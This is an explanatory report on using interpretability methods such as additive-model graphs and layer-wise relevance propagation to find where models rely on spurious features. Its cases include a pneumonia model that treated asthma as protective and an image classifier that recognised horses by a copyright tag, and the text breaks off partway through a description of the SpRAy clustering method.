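# Using interpretability to check that a model solves a problem by sound means and does not rely on spurious features

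## Spurious features, and why models that rely on them fail on new data

In machine learning, the Clever Hans effect occurs when a model gets right answers by using a cue that has no real connection with the question. It is named after a horse in early 1900s Germany that appeared to read, count and do sums, tapping out each answer with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst published *Clever Hans*, which described tests showing how he did it. When the questioner knew the number on a card, Hans tapped it correctly 98% of the time, but when nobody present knew it, he was right 8% of the time. In tests with large blinders, he was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Hans was reacting to a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without noticing when the taps reached the number they had in mind.

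An ordinary exhibition could not have exposed this, because the questioner knew the answers. The standard test of a machine-learning model has a similar weakness, because its questions come from the same source as the training data and carry the same accidental cues. Interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their outputs, offers another kind of check. Researchers can find out what the model relies on, then ask whether someone who knows the subject would accept it.

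### Genuine features, spurious features and confounders

A model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays should use opacity, the cloudy areas that the disease produces in the lung. Opacity is a genuine feature, something in the input that experts accept as connected with the answer. A spurious feature also predicts the answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection with how the answer comes about.

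In 2018, Zech and colleagues found a well-known example in heatmaps from a pneumonia model. The model had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient at the corner of the picture (Bell and Wang, 2024, *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*). The token's position varied slightly between hospitals, and so did the rate of pneumonia. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) reports that the model could identify the hospital almost perfectly and used this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make reasonably good predictions. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

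A decision rule that relies on a spurious feature is a shortcut, also called the Clever Hans effect. The hospital in this example is a confounder, a factor that influences both the input and the label and so makes them correlate without one causing the other. Many machine-learning papers use "confounder" for the token itself, which the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) advises against. The move to new hospitals is a distribution shift, a change between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

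Some spurious features come from the world and some from the way people collect data. The survey's running example is a model that sorts pictures of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds spend more time on water, so a watery background would predict the label even in a perfect sample of the world's birds. Now suppose that one photographer, who signs every picture, supplied all the waterbirds. The signature would also predict the label, but only because of who sent in the pictures. More careful collection would remove the signature but not the correlation between water and waterbirds. Geirhos and colleagues point out that simply making a dataset much larger does not remove opportunities to rely on spurious features either.

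### What counts as sound means

A model solves a problem by sound means when an expert would accept that the features it uses, and the operations it performs on them, are connected with the answer. The method can differ from the one people use. For example, a slide rule multiplies by adding lengths that represent logarithms, a method that any mathematician would accept although hardly anyone uses it in their head. Geirhos and colleagues make the same allowance for medicine, where the aim may be to improve on human performance, and a model that copied the doctor's rule exactly would not achieve that.

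Researchers disagree about what makes a correlation spurious. In statistics, any non-causal correlation is spurious, but Bell and Wang found that very few machine-learning papers relied on this definition. Their review, which began with a close reading of 65 papers, identified four practical standards: a model should use correlations that are relevant to the task, that hold on unseen data, that a human would use, or that do no social or ethical harm. The metal token fails all four, but in other cases the choice of definition matters. For example, the height of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, and neither causes the other. A model that predicted tides from moonlight would rely on a correlation that is spurious in the statistical sense, but it might still do reasonably well as long as the moon's orbit didn't change, so the correlation would be fairly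 harmless in forecasting.

In this report, a model solves a problem by "sound means" roughly when it relies on features that experts would judge relevant to the problem. How well the model performs on unseen data is strong evidence about soundness, but a separate matter. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey by Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), instead emphasizes performance on new data, and counts features as spurious because their correlations tend to change when the data shift. In most practical cases, the same features are spurious on both views.

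Inspecting a model cannot determine whether a feature is spurious, because that depends on the task. An explanation can establish that a bird classifier uses the background, which is spurious if the task is to recognise the kind of bird. If the task is instead to say what habitat the picture shows, the background is the genuine feature and the bird's shape is the distraction, even though the network could be identical.

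*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged cancerous, so the marks carried real information, perhaps including some that the picture alone did not contain. But the marks are useless to a model meant to help doctors make that judgement, because no one has drawn them yet. Recognising this problem requires specialised knowledge of when doctors mark lesions.

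The strength of a correlation also does not determine whether it is spurious. An earlier survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label and occurs in more than one class. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* contains a seemingly decisive objection to this definition, which is that a correlation can be perfect in the data and still be spurious. If every sick patient's scan carried a tag and no healthy patient's did, the tag would predict the label without error but have nothing to do with the disease.

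### A worked example

Suppose a collection of chest X-rays comes from equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, and a model can use only two features. Opacity, the genuine feature, agrees with the label 75% of the time. A tag in the corner, the spurious feature, agrees with it 95% of the time. The two features are independent given the label, which means that among sick patients alone, or healthy patients alone, the tag gives no information about the opacity.

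The best possible classifier for this data follows from Bayes' rule. When pieces of evidence are independent given the label, their log-odds add up, and each feature contributes the logarithm of how often it is right divided by how often it is wrong:

- opacity: ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10
- tag: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94

The classifier adds the numbers, counting each as positive if its feature points to "sick" and negative if it points to "healthy", and answers "sick" when the total is above zero. Since the tag's 2.94 is larger than the lung's 1.10, the total always has the same sign as the tag's number. If the lung looks clear and the tag points to "sick", the total is about 1.8, or odds of roughly 6 to 1 that the patient is sick. So the best classifier always follows the tag, and would give the same answers if it ignored the rest of the picture.

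Out of 800 new images from the same source, the expected counts are these:

| Images | Number | Classifier that follows the tag | Classifier that follows the opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag right, opacity right | 570 | right | right |
| Tag right, opacity wrong | 190 | right | wrong |
| Tag wrong, opacity right | 30 | wrong | right |
| Tag wrong, opacity wrong | 10 | wrong | wrong |

The tag rule gets 760 of the 800 right, or 95%. The opacity rule gets 600, or 75%. On held-out data, meaning data set aside from the same collection, the tag rule will score twenty points higher, so a developer who compares the two will choose it.

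At a hospital where the tags bear no relation to disease, the tag rule scores 50%, the same as guessing. At a second hospital, where the tag agrees with the label only 10% of the time, it scores 10%. The opacity rule scores 75% at both. The model's confidence stays high because it still adds up the weights it learned in training. It assigns its answer a probability of about 98% when the two features agree and 86% when they differ. At the second hospital, its average confidence is therefore about 90%, even though nine in ten of its answers are wrong.

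The original 800 images already contained evidence that the tag rule would fail, but the average accuracy did not show it. The images fall into four groups by label and tag. In two of these groups, which together contain 40 images, the tag is misleading and the tag rule gets every image wrong. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup a model handles worst, is therefore 0%, compared with 75% for the opacity rule. Developers can compute this number only if they have thought to divide the images by tag and have enough images in the small groups. A test set of 100 would contain about five with a misleading tag. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) found that this scarcity makes it unreliable to choose between models on validation data, the held-out data that developers use for that choice.

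The tag rule's accuracy equals how often the tag agrees with the label, so it beats the opacity rule wherever they agree more than 75% of the time. A hospital that uses the tags in nearly the same way as the first one would be better off with the tag rule for as long as that practice lasts, but the training data doesn't indicate how long that will be.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) reports an experiment with almost the same structure, using a real neural network. The task was to sort handwritten digits into 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. The experimenters flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that the digit's shape agreed with the label 75% of the time, and then coloured each digit red or green. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in a second, and 10% in the test set. A network trained on both training sets in the ordinary way scored 87.4% on the training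 data and 17.1% on the test data. A network given only grey images scored 73.5% on the training data and 73.0% on the test data. The first network's test score was somewhat above the 10% that colour alone would give, so it had presumably learned something from the shapes, but colour mostly decided its answers.

### Why training favours shortcuts

Ordinary training adjusts a model to make its average error on the training examples as small as possible. For the X-rays, that average is

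average error = 0.95 × (error where the tag is right) + 0.05 × (error where the tag is wrong)

The tag rule's average error is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The opacity rule is wrong a quarter of the time in both groups, so its average error is 0.25. The tag rule therefore does better on this measure, even though it gets every image in the smaller group wrong. Ye and colleagues contrast the average with the worst-group loss, which is the largest error in any group. By that measure, the tag rule gets the worst possible value, 1, and the opacity rule stays at 0.25. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression models, which implies that relying on a spurious correlation can improve performance on data like the training data.

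D'Amour and colleagues call such cases structural. The best predictor for the training data has to use the spurious feature, so any competent training procedure will find it, and any remedy will lower accuracy on the original test (by twenty points in the X-ray example). This explains shortcuts only where the genuine features are weak. There are two further explanations for why shortcuts also appear where the genuine features are good.

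One reason models rely on spurious features is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to settle on simple patterns over more complicated ones. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, illustrate it with white swans and bears. Colour separates most of the pictures but fails on polar bears, which are also white. Shape could be an almost perfect guide but is harder to compute. To define "simple" precisely, they built artificial datasets in which they could count the straight pieces a decision boundary needs. A simple feature needs one piece, because everything above a threshold belongs to one class. For a complex feature, the two classes alternate in bands, and five bands need four pieces.

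The experimenters then tested which features a trained network used by shuffling the values of one set of features at a time across examples. If accuracy falls to chance, the network depends on the shuffled features; if accuracy does not change, the network does not use them. When one simple feature and many complex ones were all perfectly predictive, the networks used only the simple feature. More surprisingly, they still used only that feature after the experimenters added noise to it, so that it could reach only 95% accuracy while each complex feature could reach 100%. The networks were therefore five points less accurate than they could have been, even on their own training distribution. Combining several networks, or training them on deliberately perturbed inputs, did not fix the problem.

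These datasets are synthetic, and Shah and colleagues conjecture that the finding extends to natural data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues note that earlier demonstrations depended on such datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They supply a definition and establish the bias rigorously, though only for networks with a single hidden layer. Simplicity also does not explain every shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* cites work in which models learned spurious features that were no easier than the genuine ones.

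The other explanation is underspecification, the word D'Amour and colleagues use when a training procedure could return many different models that are equally good on held-out data. If opacity in the X-ray example also agreed with the label 95% of the time, the tag rule and the opacity rule would both score 95%. So would any rule that follows both features when they agree and either one when they differ, because each is right in half of the cases where they differ. At the hospital where the tag agrees 10% of the time, the tag rule would score 10% and the opacity rule 95%. The original data don't favour either rule, so which one the model learns depends on something else, such as the network's design or its random starting weights.

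In a small demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network could therefore tell them apart by the object's shape, its position, or the number of white pixels (moons are smaller). People use shape, but the network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects moved to other corners. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because its design makes it look for the same patterns everywhere in the picture.

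Evidence from full-sized models is in some ways more worrying, because only the random seed varied. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier 50 times. Accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a model's score on the standard test barely predicted its score on the pixelated images. They also made 100 versions of a language model that rates how similar two sentences are. Their ratings all correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. But the versions differed much more in how strongly they linked professions with gender. The correlation between those links and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

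Models trained by the same procedure can therefore differ in whether they rely on a shortcut, so using an explanation to check one model gives limited assurance about the next. When the cause is underspecification, a sound model with the same test score exists, and steering training towards it need not reduce accuracy.

### Kinds of explanation

Researchers use several kinds of explanation to find out what a model relies on.

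- An attribution map gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the output, often as a heatmap over the picture. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network one layer at a time, is one way to compute it.
- A concept score measures how sensitive the output is to an idea that people have specified in advance, for instance by collecting pictures with and without a metal token.
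- Influential training examples are the ones whose removal from the training data would most change a given output. If they all carry the same tag and otherwise have little in common, the tag becomes a suspect.
- A counterfactual is an altered version of an input, made to show what would change the model's answer. Delzer and Bender describe methods that look for the smallest change that flips the decision.
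- A circuit is a set of internal components, and the connections between them, that together produce a behaviour. The components may be single units of the network, or directions in its activity that researchers find with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first one's internal activations as a sum of a few directions, many of which people can interpret.

Any of these explanations can be wrong about the model. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model relies on, whether or not that is sensible. If a model uses the tag rule, a heatmap that highlights the corner of the X-ray is faithful, even though it looks alarming. A heatmap that highlights the lungs would falsely reassure readers that the model relies on them.

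### Explain, compare, intervene, test

For that reason an explanation on its own is weak evidence, and a full investigation has four steps.

The investigator first uses one or more of these methods to explain the model's decisions, which yields a claim such as "the model relies on the corner of the image", and then compares that claim with what people know about the subject. A radiologist knows that lungs do not extend into the corner, and a technician would know what the token is for. Geirhos and colleagues recommend a rule adapted from animal psychology, that investigators should not credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its results equally well. Investigators can apply this rule by testing how much a model can do without the genuine feature. For example, researchers have built systems that answered questions about a film without seeing it.

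Next the investigator intervenes by deliberately changing an input or an internal activation and checking whether the output changes. In the X-ray example, the investigator would switch the tag and leave the lung alone. The tag rule's answer would change every time, but it would never change if the investigator altered only the opacity. Inside a network, the usual intervention is an ablation, which removes a component or replaces its value with zero or its average. Pfungst ran a similar test on Hans. Having concluded that the horse responded to the questioner's posture, he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14 times. Twenty-six tests of this sort gave similar results.

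An intervention confirms that the model relies on the feature, and a test on shifted data then measures how much harm the reliance does. A common form of this test is external validation, which uses data from a source that supplied none of the training data, although a new source can share the old one's spurious features. The test sometimes comes first. Bell and Wang note that researchers usually start to look for spurious correlations only after a model has failed a test, and Pfungst began with cards that only the horse could see. A drop in accuracy alone does not identify its cause, since a new hospital differs from the old one in its scanners and patients as well as its tags. For the X-ray model, the test that best isolates the effect of the tags would use scans from the original hospital with the tags assigned at random. The tag rule's accuracy would fall from 95% to 50%, and the opacity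 rule's would stay at 75%.

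## A pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a research project in the United States in the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. A model would estimate each patient's risk of death, and patients at low risk could take antibiotics at home. One of the systems learned if-then rules from hospital records, and it produced the rule that patients with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia. Doctors would expect the opposite, since asthma is a lung disease.

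The pattern in the records was real. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The project's neural networks were its most accurate models and had presumably learned the same pattern, but the researchers decided not to try them on patients. They knew how to fix the asthma problem, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see, for example that pregnancy lowers risk. They went ahead with readable models such as logistic regression. These had also learned that asthma was protective, but the researchers could correct the error by changing one number.

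### Why an accurate prediction would endanger patients

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model on the records of 14,199 adults at 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom died. Every patient had been admitted. The 46 features described the patient's history, examination, laboratory tests and chest X-ray, but not the treatment that followed.

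A model trained on these records estimates how likely a patient is to die given the usual hospital care, but a doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs to know how likely the patient is to die at home. Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, had already listed this assumption as a limitation of the rule learner. The assumption is reasonable for patients who would recover anywhere, but it fails for patients whose risk is low because of hospital care.

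Some invented numbers show how badly it can fail. Suppose that two groups of patients look equally ill on arrival, and that their risks of death are these:

| | With usual hospital care | At home |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 0.8% | 4% |
| No asthma | 1.5% | 2% |

The project's doctors wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients the model classified as low-risk. With a cut-off of 1%, a hospital following the model would send patients with asthma home and admit the others. Of every 1,000 patients with asthma, 40 would die, while the model would predict 8 deaths.

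Testing the model beforehand would not reveal this problem. Among new patients with asthma who received the usual care, about 8 in 1,000 would die, as predicted. External validation at any hospital that also sent these patients to intensive care would give the same result, and so would a separate check of the asthma subgroup. The X-ray model that relied on a metal token failed at a new hospital, but the pneumonia model would fail even at the original one. Acting on its predictions would cause a distribution shift, because patients with asthma would no longer receive the treatment that had made the predictions accurate.

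Asthma is also an unusual feature to find behind a shortcut because it is medically relevant to pneumonia. A doctor who saw only a list of the model's most important features would have no reason to object to it, since the error is in the direction of the effect the model assigns to asthma. Researchers often call this problem confounding by treatment, although strictly speaking intensive care is a mediator rather than a confounder, because patients receive it as a result of their asthma and it improves their survival.

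### Reading an additive model

Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with a generalised additive model, which computes a separate contribution from each feature and adds them up. Their version, called GA²M, also includes terms for some pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability of death. The function g converts that probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a function of one feature and can take almost any shape. Logistic regression is the special case in which they are all straight lines. Each fᵢⱼ depends on two features together, so cancer, for instance, can add more risk at one age than at another. Training first fits the single-feature functions, using many small decision trees, and then looks for pairs that explain some of the remaining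 error. The pneumonia model had 46 single-feature terms and 10 pairs.

A doctor can read each single-feature term as a graph of the feature's contribution to risk, in log-odds, against its value. Terms for pairs of features are shown as heatmaps. A baseline risk of 10% corresponds to log-odds of about −2.2. Being under 50 contributes −0.27, which would lower the risk to about 8% if every other term were zero. On the same assumption, being 86 contributes about 0.35 and would raise the risk from 10% to nearly 14%, and a temperature above 41.5°C contributes at least 1 and would raise it from 10% to at least 23%. The asthma graph has only two levels, and the level for "yes" was below zero, which means that having asthma lowered the predicted risk.

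These graphs are faithful by construction because together they are the whole model. Adding up their heights for a patient gives exactly the model's answer.

This readability came with little or no loss of accuracy. Caruana and colleagues trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.

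| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (decision trees trained in sequence) | 0.849 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

The comparison did not include a neural network, but Caruana and colleagues put the 1990s network about 0.02 above logistic regression on these patients, roughly level with the additive model. They also cite a much wider gap on the project's second dataset, where a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. That gap probably overstates how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. The scores come from *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), where logistic regression scored 0.83 with 1,200 training cases but 0.77 with 1,601, possibly because of how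 it selected variables. A rule learner scored 0.85 on the same patients, which was not significantly worse than the network.

### What else the graphs contained

The new model also learned the asthma pattern, and its graphs showed similar patterns that researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, get care earlier and more aggressively, and they recommended investigating before removing the terms from the model.

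The graph for heart rate was high for very slow and very fast hearts but flat between 40 and 120, and the data contained no patients with a recorded rate in that range. The database used zero both for normal values and for missing ones, and 91% of patients had a zero. Risk was also lower for patients with no recorded value for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. This is probably because doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy, so the model was partly relying on the doctors' judgement.

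Age was the hardest feature to interpret. Risk jumped slightly at 67 and again at 86, then fell after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggested that the first jump might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and that the second might reflect doctors treating patients over 85 differently. They thought the fall after 100 was probably noise, because the data contained very few patients that old.

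### Editing a term

A doctor who distrusts a term can redraw its graph or delete it, which sets its contribution to zero for every patient. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one leaves the average risk score unchanged. Wang, Kale and colleagues built GAM Changer, a tool for making these edits, and used it with a physician on the pneumonia model (*Interpretability, Then What?*, 2022). They set the effect of asthma to zero, smoothed the rise in predicted risk between ages 81 and 87, and raised the predicted risk of the oldest patients to match that of slightly younger ones.

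The edit for the oldest patients lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. Among the 28 validation patients it affected, the edited model wrongly classed two more survivors as likely to die. Such figures can help catch blunders, but they can't establish whether an edit is right. The validation patients received the same care as the training patients, so even a perfect correction for asthma would lower measured accuracy.

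A doctor also can't determine the correct value from the records. Setting it to zero gives patients with asthma an average risk, which Wang and colleagues call a conservative edit, since the true risk may well be higher. Caruana and colleagues believe it is much higher for patients who stay out of hospital. Finding the correct value would require data on how patients with asthma fare at home, and the dataset includes no patients treated there.

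Correlated features further complicate the remedy. Some of the benefit of intensive care may also be in the graphs for other features, such as chronic lung disease, and it would remain there if a doctor deleted only the asthma term.

Removing asthma from the data and retraining can be worse. Suppose that asthma contributes −0.5 and wheezing +0.1, and that 60% of patients who wheeze have asthma, compared with 5% of the rest. In a linear model with only these two features, dropping asthma would change the weight on wheezing by −0.5 × (0.60 − 0.05), or about −0.28, so wheezing would appear protective, at about −0.18. A logistic model would behave similarly. The dangerous pattern would remain, but in a feature that people are less likely to suspect. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, propose adding information instead, such as whether the patient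 had recently seen a lung specialist. They expect that a retrained model would then show asthma by itself as raising the risk. This seems a better approach where hospitals have recorded the right information, but Weld and Bansal describe it only as a possibility and did not test it.

Editing a model also gives the editor a lot of power. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the tool on a model of loan repayment. The model gave lower scores to applicants with very little debt. Five participants thought this pattern made sense, since such people may have little experience with loans, but two of those five removed it anyway. One of the two said a model should not give people lower scores for having no debt. The other worried that with such a tool "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

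Hospital researchers have since applied the method to other predictions. *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* describes how clinicians inspected every graph and the team removed 18 because they were hard to interpret, reflected quirks of the data or contradicted medical knowledge. Clinicians understood the models easily, but the researchers called the results mixed. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* uses additive models to study medical practice. Doctors often start or change a treatment when a measurement crosses a threshold, which can leave a jump in the risk curve. Models built from decision trees can represent jumps that smoother models miss.

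### Associations, causes and trials

An additive model shows exactly how its prediction depends on each feature, but that dependence is only an association. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the graphs causally, and note that many would change if the model were retrained with features added or removed. A bump in a graph could come from overfitting, a correlated feature, an unmeasured variable, or a real effect. Training on a fresh sample could rule out overfitting but would not distinguish between the other explanations.

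People who knew how hospitals treat patients with asthma attributed the pattern to the earlier and more intensive care these patients receive. This explanation is very plausible, but it can't be checked against the 46 features because none of them records intensive care. Later accounts are more cautious than the original. Wang and colleagues, who include Caruana, say only that the pattern "could be" due to such care.

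Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would measure the risk at home directly, but Cooper and colleagues rejected this in 1997 as unethical because some severely ill patients would have to stay at home. Including outpatients in the data helps only partly. The second dataset included them, and its neural network recommended home treatment for 394 of 686 test patients. Only 5 of the 394 (1.3%) died or had another of the serious outcomes the model was meant to predict. But doctors had admitted 132 of the 394 to hospital, and the 2005 paper acknowledges that nobody knows how those patients would have fared at home. Its counts imply that 3 of the 5 bad outcomes were among the 132, a rate of 2.3% even with hospital care, compared with 0.8% among the 262 treated at home. These counts are small, but they give some reason to doubt that the admitted patients would have been as safe at home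 as the other 262.

In 1997, Cooper and colleagues suggested a more acceptable trial, which would randomly assign doctors to have access to a model's predictions or not and compare their patients' outcomes. Such a trial tests the effects of acting on the model, which can't be tested with held-out data. A controlled trial of a different pneumonia model, with 1,743 patients, found that giving doctors its predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients' well-being. Predicting death from hospital records can therefore be useful for admission decisions, at least when doctors can overrule the model.

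Reading every term is practical only for fairly small models. Caruana and colleagues also predicted hospital readmission using 3,956 features, but displayed only the terms that mattered most for a given patient. A dangerous term that affects few patients could easily go unread in such a model. Weld and Bansal found that readable models performed far worse than neural networks on images and text, which may have millions of inputs.

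## An image classifier that recognised horses by a source tag

Researchers can't read an image classifier's terms directly, so they usually have to explain it after training. One of the best-known findings from such explanations concerns PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that computer-vision researchers used for years to compare models. Models must identify which of 20 kinds of object, such as horses, boats and aeroplanes, appear in each photograph. About a fifth of the horse photographs came from one horse-themed website and had its copyright tag near the bottom edge, and a leading model had learned to use the tag to recognise horses.

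*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) first reported the problem, eight years after the collection appeared. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), by a largely overlapping team, added tests and a way to search a whole dataset for similar problems. Samek and Müller (2019) note in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that a program had collected the photographs from Flickr, and they assume that nobody had systematically checked the thousands of images for tags.

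### Two classifiers with nearly the same score

The model that used the tag was a Fisher vector classifier, a type common before neural networks became dominant. It describes many small patches of the picture and measures how they differ from 256 typical patches. It does this for the whole picture and for seven parts of it (three strips and four quarters). A linear classifier then turns the results into a score for each kind of object. The researchers compared it with a neural network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and then on PASCAL VOC photographs.

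Lapuschkin and colleagues report the average precision of both models. A model's average precision is 100 if it ranks every picture containing the object above every picture without it.

| Object | Fisher vector model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Boat | 70.9 | 77.2 |
| Aeroplane | 79.1 | 88.1 |
| Sheep | 49.6 | 74.0 |
| Average of all 20 | 60.0 | 72.1 |

The network was much more accurate overall than the Fisher vector model, but the two were almost equal on horses. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's highlighted the bottom left corner, where the tag was. Heatmaps averaged over many horse pictures showed the same difference.

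The researchers then edited the tag out of a horse picture. The Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. They also pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car on a meadow. The Fisher vector model had correctly found no horse in the original picture, but it classified the edited one as a horse.

These edits covered only a few pictures, but Lapuschkin and colleagues also split the test set's horse pictures by whether they had a tag. The Fisher vector model recognised a considerably larger share of the tagged pictures, while the tag made little difference to the network. The tag can't fully explain the Fisher vector model's score, because four in five horse pictures didn't have one. Many of the untagged pictures came from riding competitions, where the model relied partly on the wooden hurdles.

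The same model recognised boats mainly by the water below them. It even treated boats that blocked the water as evidence against "boat". It also treated the surroundings of a shipwreck on land as evidence against "boat", and labelled the wreck an aeroplane. The network treated the wreck's outline as evidence for "boat".

Lapuschkin and colleagues offer several reasons for the difference between the models. The Fisher vector model has separate inputs for each part of the picture, which makes it easy to learn that something in one corner predicts the label. It was also trained on a fairly small set of images, whereas the network had already trained on similar animals, such as zebras, in ImageNet. These explanations are plausible, but the comparison can't separate their effects because the models differed in both design and training data.

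### How layer-wise relevance propagation works

The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The method divides a model's output score among the pixels. It starts with the score as the output's relevance and works backwards one layer at a time, splitting each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it in proportion to their contributions.

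If unit i has activation aᵢ, and its connection to unit j has weight wᵢⱼ, then its contribution to j is zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ. The basic rule for the relevance of unit i is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

The fractions for each unit j add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. At the end, the relevances of all the pixels p add up to the model's output:

Σₚ Rₚ = f(x)

For a small example, suppose that a network has three inputs, which equal 1 if the picture contains a tag, a horse or a car, and 0 otherwise. It has two hidden units, A and B, that can't go below zero:

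- A = max(0, 6 × tag + 2 × horse)
- B = max(0, 2 × horse − 1 × car)
- horse score = A + 2B

For a picture that contains all three, A is 8, B is 1 and the score is 10. A contributed 8 of that 10 and B contributed 2, so those are their relevances. The rule then splits A's 8 into 6 for the tag and 2 for the horse. B's inputs were 2 from the horse and −1 from the car, which total 1, so the horse receives 2/1 × 2 = 4 and the car receives −1/1 × 2 = −2.

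| Input | Relevance through A | Relevance through B | Total relevance | Change in score if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 6 | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| Horse | 2 | 4 | 6 | −4 |
| Car | 0 | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Sum | 8 | 2 | 10 | |

The relevances add up to 10, as they should. The tag and the horse have equal relevance, but removing the horse lowers the score by only 4, because B stops at zero. So even a correctly computed heatmap doesn't show exactly how the score would change if part of the picture changed. Finding that out requires an intervention, such as cutting out the tag.

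The division is also not unique. Another rule, which passes relevance back only through positive contributions, would give the tag 6, the horse 4 and the car 0, which also add up to 10. When Bach and colleagues introduced the method, they warned that many divisions satisfy the conservation equation and that some are not meaningful. For example, a rule that ignored the signs of the contributions would count the car as evidence for a horse. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that under some rules an input the model does not use can still receive relevance.

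Researchers choose different rules for different models and layers. The basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because it then divides by a number close to zero. For the Fisher vector model, the researchers added a constant to the denominator. This prevents the instability, but relevance is no longer exactly conserved. They also spread the relevance of each patch evenly over its pixels, so the heatmaps are coarse.

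In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach and colleagues tested these heatmaps by disturbing the most relevant parts of each picture first and measuring how quickly the score fell. It fell faster than when they disturbed parts in a random order, so the heatmaps contained information about what the model relied on. Researchers disagree about how reliable attribution maps are in general, but in this case the edited pictures also confirmed that the model relied on the tag.

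The method is still being developed. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) adapts it to use the record of operations that deep-learning software already keeps for training, to try to make it work on any kind of model.

### Clustering the heatmaps

Samek and Müller point out that a heatmap can expose a shortcut from a single test image. This only works if the image contains the spurious feature. Someone who looked at the heatmaps of ten random horse pictures would have about an 11% chance of seeing no tag (0.8¹⁰). If a spurious feature appeared in only 1% of pictures, they would have a 37% chance of missing it even after looking at 100.

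Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the heatmaps of a whole class into groups for people to inspect. It has four main steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture in the class, such as all the horses.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size. The researchers used a grid of 20 by 20, and other sizes from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.
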